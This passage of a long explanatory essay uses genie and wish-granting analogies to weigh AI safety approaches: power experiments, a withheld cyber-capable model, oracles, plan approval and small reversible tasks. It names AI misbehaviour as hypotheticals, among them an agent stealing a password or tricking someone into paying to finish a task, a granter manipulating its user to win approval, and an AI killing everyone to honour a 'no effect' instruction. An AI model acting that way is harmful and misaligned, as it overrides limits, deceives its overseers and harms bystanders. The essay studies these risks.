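| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. The effect of having more followers also had another possible explanation, because the same total loss was spread over three people, so each lost only 20 points.

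A general power consists of extra options, so the result for options is the relevant one. In the repeat experiment, 25% of leaders with three options took the selfish one. Among leaders with four, 29% took that same option and another 22% took the new, more selfish one, so nearly all the extra selfishness came from the new option. The new option also paid three times as much, so the experiment can't show whether power changed the leaders or just tempted them more, though a genie's gift would both change and tempt its holder.

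A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to showing a change in the person. Before choosing any leaders, they asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% picked the selfish option. The leaders then made fifteen decisions, and some gained followers and options along the way. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. People who scored higher on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

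The wider evidence is less gloomy. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how helpful people were. The effect depended on whether their behaviour was public. Power made people more helpful in public, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. In private, the estimated effect was negative, though chance could explain that result. Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that made clear whether the behaviour was public or private.

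Power may free people to act on whatever they already want. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a review with 269,534 participants, links power to greater attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. Lower inhibition can also help others. In experiments reported in *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to accept damage to their own reputation to prevent harm.

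None of these experiments gave anyone much power. A student who can take a few francs from three classmates has far less power than Fotheringay, and the results may not apply to someone like him. But they are evidence against relying on good intentions, since most of the Swiss leaders had stated good intentions before the game began.

### A capability kept from the public

AI companies have begun to treat some general capabilities as more dangerous than the particular results they produce. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public but, through *Project Glasswing*, gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Cisco and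 Amazon Web Services, so that they could secure important software first.

A repaired web browser is harmless, and almost everyone would welcome it. The ability to find flaws in any browser is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic could not make that ability safe by checking what it was for, so it checked who would hold it. The public was meant to get safer software without getting the power to find the flaws.

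Anthropic has widened access only slowly. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company launched the project with nearly 50 partners and invited about 150 more organisations in June. It also limited later versions to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that restricted how people could use the power, rather than who could hold it, by passing some requests to a weaker model.

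Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's gain in exploiting flaws was real and put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, because spending on the search had jumped during the project along with the number of reported flaws. The UK's AISI, which tested the model directly, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

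Seven months is a short lead. If other developers keep to the trend, keeping such a model from the public gives defenders only months to repair their software before the ability spreads anyway. A genie's gift might have no rival for centuries, so everyone else could suffer under a bad holder for longer, with no way to catch up.

### When a person's mistakes can no longer be corrected

Someone who favors asking for a power can accept all these dangers and still prefer to have a human act rather than the granter. The Outcome Pump blew up the building the moment the user pressed Enter. A person works more slowly and can change their mind, and other people can see what they are doing and stop them.

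How much this helps depends on the harm done before somebody steps in, which is roughly:

harm = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose a holder diverts ten cubic metres of water a minute from a river onto land they wrongly think is empty. A farmer notices after an hour and needs another hour to find the holder and stop them. By then, 1,200 cubic metres of water have reached the land, enough to cover a one-hectare field to a depth of 12 centimetres. In the same two hours, a holder with a thousand times the power would cover a square kilometre with more than a metre of water, and people might drown.

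The reply therefore fails once a single use of the power can do irreparable harm before anyone can notice and stop it. Fotheringay's order to the Earth was far past that point, and many weaker powers are past it too, including the power to release a disease.

Even a weak power can cross the line. An invisible holder can do no more damage per minute than anyone else, but people may never notice it. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that power is also least likely to make people kind when their behaviour is hidden. If a holder can overpower or persuade anyone who objects, nobody can stop the damage even after noticing it. The holder need not be malicious. The assistants that moved boxes around a grid weakened bystanders without aiming to.

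Unlimited power is safer in one respect, because its holder can repair almost any harm, as Fotheringay did when he restored the world after destroying it. Intermediate powers are the worst in this respect, since they can be large enough to destroy a city but not to rebuild it or revive the dead. However, repair by someone with unlimited power depends on that one person noticing the harm and wanting to undo it, and a holder who has edited away their regret or handed their judgement to an earring may do neither.

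The reply holds for someone with a crane, a fast car or a large fortune, because neighbours, courts and competitors can usually limit the damage. It is doubtful for a head of government who controls the army and the newspapers. Someone much more powerful than that would still understand what other people want, unlike the Outcome Pump, but nobody could make them act on it.

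## Other requests that avoid naming an outcome

A wisher who doubts that anyone should hold a general power can avoid naming an outcome in other ways, such as leaving the decision to the granter or asking only for a fact. Most of these requests give the wisher less to misuse than a general power would, but some require even more of the granter.

### "Do what I should wish for"

The shortest alternative is Yudkowsky's "do what I should wish for", which leaves the granter to work out what the wisher would ask for if they judged well. As he points out, a faithful granter would do this without being asked. A literal granter would need a definition of "should" that is as long as a full description of the wisher's morality.

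Commenters on the essay tried to avoid this problem by asking for a better granter. One wished for a genie that shared all of the wisher's standards of judgement. Another pointed out that the genie could take any other genie and change the wisher's standards to match. It might be even quicker to kill the wisher and supply a lifeless object, since neither would have any standards that could differ.

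A third commenter thought the right answer, at least in prayer, was to change the wisher, because someone whose judgement matches God's can't wish for anything God won't grant. The commenter added that some Christian mystics thought the best prayer asks for nothing. Changing oneself in this way may suit a believer who already trusts God, but someone who doesn't know the genie has no reason to adopt its values.

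Deferring to a wish-granter is not always the best wish, even if the granter is trustworthy. One critic of Yudkowsky's classification recalled being five years old, with a mother who would grant almost any reasonable request. Asking her for "whatever I should want" would have been safe, but she might have bought the wrong flavour of ice cream. A granter can share someone's standards without knowing their tastes, and naming the flavour supplies that information. Wishing is therefore unnecessary only if the granter also knows everything relevant about the wisher.

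A person's standards may also work only on the choices people normally face. Tastiness was once a fair guide to which foods were healthy, but manufacturers can now search a much wider range of foods and find ones that taste better and nourish worse. A granter would search an even wider range. If it judged by everything the wisher cares about, including their health, it would avoid the bad food. But it could still neglect things that people don't realise they value because ordinary life has always supplied them.

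### Endlessly many trial wishes

In a 2012 online discussion, one participant tried to define the right wish without relying on the granter's idea of "should". The granter would work out what the participant would wish for first, what they would wish for next, and so on forever. Each time, the participant would believe that this wish was their last and would replace all the earlier ones. The granter would then carry out the wish the series settled on.

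The attraction is that the wisher can learn from mistakes, like the holder of a power, but the mistakes are only hypothetical. This works only if the wisher remembers the earlier trials. A character in the computer game *Planescape: Torment* tells a story about an old man with no memory. A hag offers him his third wish and explains that his second put everything back as it was before the first. He asks to know who he is, and as she grants the wish, she tells him that it was also his first.

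Remembering does not guarantee that the series will settle. Another participant quoted Granny Weatherwax, a witch in Terry Pratchett's novels, who says that in any story worth telling the third wish undoes the harm of the first two. If that pattern repeated, the series would cycle endlessly through two mistakes and a wish that undoes them.

The proposer had allowed for this. If there was no limit, the granter would use the wish at one particular position in the series, given by the busy beaver function of Graham's number. Graham's number has too many digits to write down in the observable universe, and the busy beaver function grows faster than any function a computer program can calculate. But in a series that repeats every three wishes, a huge position is no better than a small one, and nobody could work out in advance where in the cycle this one would fall. The wisher gets the wish that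 undoes the damage if the position is a multiple of three, but the second mistake if it is one less than a multiple of three.

The series might also end because a trial left the wisher so miserable that they wished to die. If the chance of this were one in a thousand on every trial, the chance of it happening at least once would pass 99% within five thousand trials. The proposer replied that the chance could fall with each trial, as the wisher used earlier wishes to protect themselves. If it started at 1% and halved with every trial, the total chance would never exceed 2%, however long the series ran. Another participant saw no particular reason to expect the chance per trial to fall.

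They also disagreed about whether such an ending would be a mistake. One participant argued that a person who had tried every alternative and still chose death would know more than the person who made the original wish. The proposer thought it more likely that some trial would have accidentally altered their mind in a way they would reject if they saw it now. The wisher's greater knowledge is a reason to trust their later wishes only if their basic concerns have stayed the same. One suggestion was to keep many backup copies of the wisher, let one of them try each change in a sealed-off world, and have the others vote on whether to keep it.

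To find out what someone would wish for after a million trials, the granter might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation was itself a person, who would live through every bad result. One participant objected that the wish named a huge number, and the granter would have to create and destroy at least that many copies of the wisher. The proposer had suggested giving each copy its own blissful universe, but the granter would then need to know what bliss was.

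A wisher could avoid most of these difficulties by asking to imagine ten possible wishes vividly and remember them all before choosing, which would be a request for information.

### Asking for information

A request for a fact, unlike Solomon's request for wisdom, need not change the wisher's standards. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls an AI that only answers questions an "oracle". A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks a genie seems more dangerous than an oracle. Someone who would have to keep a genie tightly confined might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints and do the building themselves.

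The 2012 discussion also included a scenario in which a genie appears and announces, "You have one wish left." The earlier wishes presumably went badly, and one participant would ask what had gone wrong with them. The answer might not help much. If the user of the Outcome Pump had asked this, a literal granter could have truthfully said that the gas main exploded, but the user needed to know that the request had rewarded only distance. The user would also have no wishes left to apply the lesson to. The same participant's alternative was a magical map showing every trapped genie in the world, which would at least provide more chances to learn.

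A true answer can itself be disastrous. The old man who met the hag used his first wish to learn who he was and his second to undo the first, so knowing was evidently worse than not knowing. Participants in the discussion said that anyone offered a "third" wish should not ask for whatever they would have chosen first. But asking what went wrong would not have saved him either, because a full answer would have told him who he was.

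Choosing a question is hard enough that people joke about asking the genie to choose it. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson repeats a joke in which someone asks a wise master what question to ask and what its answer is. The master replies that that was the right question and this reply is its answer, which is consistent but tells the questioner nothing.

NP, in Aaronson's title, is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. These are the safest questions to ask a stranger. A burglar who asks for the combination to a lock, for example, can try it. But a hostile granter can still do harm with correct answers, as the sorcerer with the captive demon found out.

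The granter's way of finding the answer may be dangerous too. A powerful literal granter asked how many people were inside the burning building might take the roof off to count them. In an older passage that *Superintelligence 15* reprints, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals. To give good answers, it has to decide what to find out, how to interpret the evidence and which of countless possible replies to give. People overlook this because answering a question like "What time is it?" feels effortless.

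*Would you ask a genie to give you the solution to alignment?* (sudo, 2022) poses its title question about a genie that does not share human values. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. JBlack, the only person to reply, said the question hardly mattered because such a magical genie was already loose. JBlack would probably ask nothing and hope the genie went away, or else ask how to align it. Asking nothing is a good policy if the genie acts only on request, but it doesn't protect anyone from a genie that acts on its own.

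### Asking to hear the plan first

A wisher can also ask for a particular outcome on condition that the granter first describes its plan and waits for approval. Jiro, the commenter who thought a superintelligent machine was bound to know what people mean, defended this method under Yudkowsky's essay. The wisher can ask what happens to the mother if the description leaves that out, and can reject a plan that involves blowing up the building, in which case the granter tries again. Jiro compared this to the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine to see whether it can pass for human. People are better at asking questions as they go than at writing a complete list in advance.

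Another commenter, MugaSofer, answered that a superintelligence could use strategies its user would not understand, and that a machine built to grant wishes might be unable to explain them. Jiro thought the wisher needed to understand only the result, because someone who doesn't know how a device works can still find out that it would kill everyone in the building. If the genie hid a result it knew the wisher would hate, it would be malicious, not merely clueless.

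Some bad results would still get past both of them. Jiro gave the example of a genie that rescues the mother by opening a door. Ten years later, an assassin shoots the mayor in the burnt-out building, through a doorway that the closed door would have blocked. But people take risks like this whenever they do anything, and Jiro saw no reason to hold a genie to a higher standard.

MugaSofer was more worried about plans that would change a whole society in subtle ways. *Superintelligence 15* explains why a description might not help with these. The future is too big and complicated to describe in a short conversation, so the granter has to choose what to mention. Suppose a plan has ten thousand consequences, the wisher would object to one of them, and the description covers fifty. A granter with no idea what might bother the wisher would have a 0.5% chance of mentioning the bad one, while a granter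 that could list the fifty consequences the wisher was most likely to object to would probably include it. The method therefore works best when the granter knows roughly where it might be wrong about the wisher's values, because it won't think to mention a problem it doesn't suspect.

The need for approval can also make the plans worse. Another commenter proposed asking for any course of action that would end with the wisher thanking the genie, without coercion. Coercion is hard to rule out, because a genie banned from tampering with the wisher's brain could still talk them into believing that they did not want their mother to live. A genie that searched every possible future for the one most likely to win approval would tend to find one designed to impress, in which people might spend their days announcing how happy they were.

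The wisher can reduce this danger by asking for the first acceptable plan instead of the most appealing one. They can also limit the search, for example by letting the granter settle only 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already face, which leaves about 33.5 million futures to choose from. This tiny share of all possible futures is unlikely to include one that looks wonderful but is terrible, provided that none of the decisions gives control to another powerful planner.

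Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page on AI systems that do limited tasks, lists similar difficulties for a machine that checks with its user, including how to decide what to ask about first and how to avoid manipulating the answer. Jiro's method is still a great improvement for a single rescue by a literal granter, since nobody would approve the explosion after hearing about it. It helps much less with a plan to reorganise a country, and it takes time that a person in a burning building may not have.

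### Asking for no effect

One participant in the 2012 discussion wished that the wish would have no effect beyond being spoken. Because the participant asked for nothing, a hostile granter seems to have nothing to twist.

One reply was that the wisher and everyone they loved would then die within about seventy years, and humanity would eventually go extinct. Someone else pointed out that this left seventy years to solve the problem another way. The wish would not cause those deaths, but the wisher would give up a chance to prevent them. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the granter was to make things worse.

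The wording is a separate problem, because "no effect" always means no difference from some baseline. The wisher probably means the world as it would have been if they had stayed silent. The granter could instead freeze the world at that moment, so that the fire stops spreading and the mother stops breathing. Or it could produce the world in which it had never appeared, reversing every earlier wish and wiping the wisher's memory. Even the first meaning is unclear in some cases. If a passer-by hears the wish and runs into the building to help, someone has to decide whether the wish caused that or only the sound of it did.

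Commenters discussed a similar instruction, for an AI to learn about the world without affecting it, and found worse possibilities. The AI might kill everyone at once, because it could then never disturb them again. It might also ignore the instruction after calculating that all its actions would eventually move the atoms in people's bodies by about the same amount.

Another participant asked the genie to destroy itself as quickly as possible without avoidable harm to anything larger than an ant. Someone replied that the genie could declare the wish contradictory, because a genie is larger than an ant.

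The best objection to the no-effect wish is that a granter willing to honour it as intended must already share the wisher's idea of what counts as an effect. The wisher could instead ask the same granter for something useful with no side effects. With any other granter, it is safer to make no wish at all.

### A small outcome that the wisher can undo

The last alternative does name an outcome, but a very small one, such as "Put a ladder against that window within ten minutes, then stop." The wisher can see whether it has happened and can take the ladder away. Arbital gives the example of asking an AI to paint one car pink. A suitable AI paints one car and stops, rather than filling the universe with pink cars, because it is not trying very hard to get the highest possible score.

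As Thomas suggested in his defence of the Outcome Pump, a small request is safer because ordinary events can satisfy it. Suppose firefighters have a one-in-twenty chance of putting up a ladder in time, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a ladder will fall off a passing lorry, injure someone and land against the wall. If the pump accepts either, the harmless event is five hundred times as likely as the harmful one. Now suppose the user demands fifty ladders. Firefighters might have a one-in-ten-million chance of bringing that many, and a lorry carrying ladders might have a one-in-a-million chance of crashing into the building. The crash would then account for about 91% of the successes.

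Even a small result can be achieved by harmful means. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an AI agent asked to schedule a meeting might steal a password to get into the user's calendar. If told to save money on a phone plan, it might cancel the plan or trick someone else into paying the bill. The user can move the meeting or take out a new plan, but can't make a stolen password secret again. The request therefore has to limit the means as well as the result.

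The main drawback of small requests is that each achieves less, so the wisher has to make more of them. With the earlier figures, fifty ordinary outcome requests carried a 64% risk of at least one disaster, and a general power with a careful holder carried 28%. If keeping each request small cut its risk from 2% to 0.2%, fifty of them would carry a 9.5% risk. But if each goal took four small requests, the wisher would need two hundred, and the risk would rise to 33%. The risk per request would have to be about 0.16% or less to match the careful holder's 28%.

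The comparison is easier for someone with one urgent goal. Four small requests at 0.2% each carry a total risk of 0.8%, while just being granted a general power carries a 20% risk. The user outside the burning building should ask for the ladder, as long as someone is there to climb it.

### The requests compared

The last row of the table describes a general power, not a limited tool such as a lifting machine.

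| Request | Dealings needed | What the wisher must specify | Literal granter | Hostile granter | Faithful granter | Can the wisher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what I should wish for | One | What "should" means | Follows whatever definition it has | Chooses a harmful standard | Works, but would have helped anyway | Only if the granter allows it |
| The result of endless trial wishes | One | What the wisher remembers, when the trials stop and how to treat copies | May find no answer, or a wish for death | Steers the trials towards a harmful wish | Probably stops after a few trials | Only if the final wish allows it |
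| Information | One per question | The question and how the granter may find the answer | Gives a true answer that may be useless | Gives a true answer that does harm | Gives a useful answer | No, but they can choose not to act on it |
| An outcome, after hearing the plan | At least two per goal | The goal and what the description must cover | Reveals obvious harm but may omit subtle harm | Offers a plan designed to win approval | Works, but slowly | Before approval, yes; afterwards, it depends on the plan |
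| No effect | One | What to compare the result with | May freeze or rewrite the world | Chooses the most harmful comparison | Nothing happens | Nothing to undo, but the chance is gone |
| A small, reversible outcome | One or more per goal | The result, the permitted means and when to stop | Usually works if an ordinary route exists | Does harm through the means | Works | Usually the result, but not always harm done on the way |
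| A general power | One | Who holds it, which goals count, what "able" means and how to stop | May supply a useless power or shrink the wisher's goals | Supplies a power that harms its holder | Works, but the holder may misuse it | Only if they can switch it off and repair what it did |
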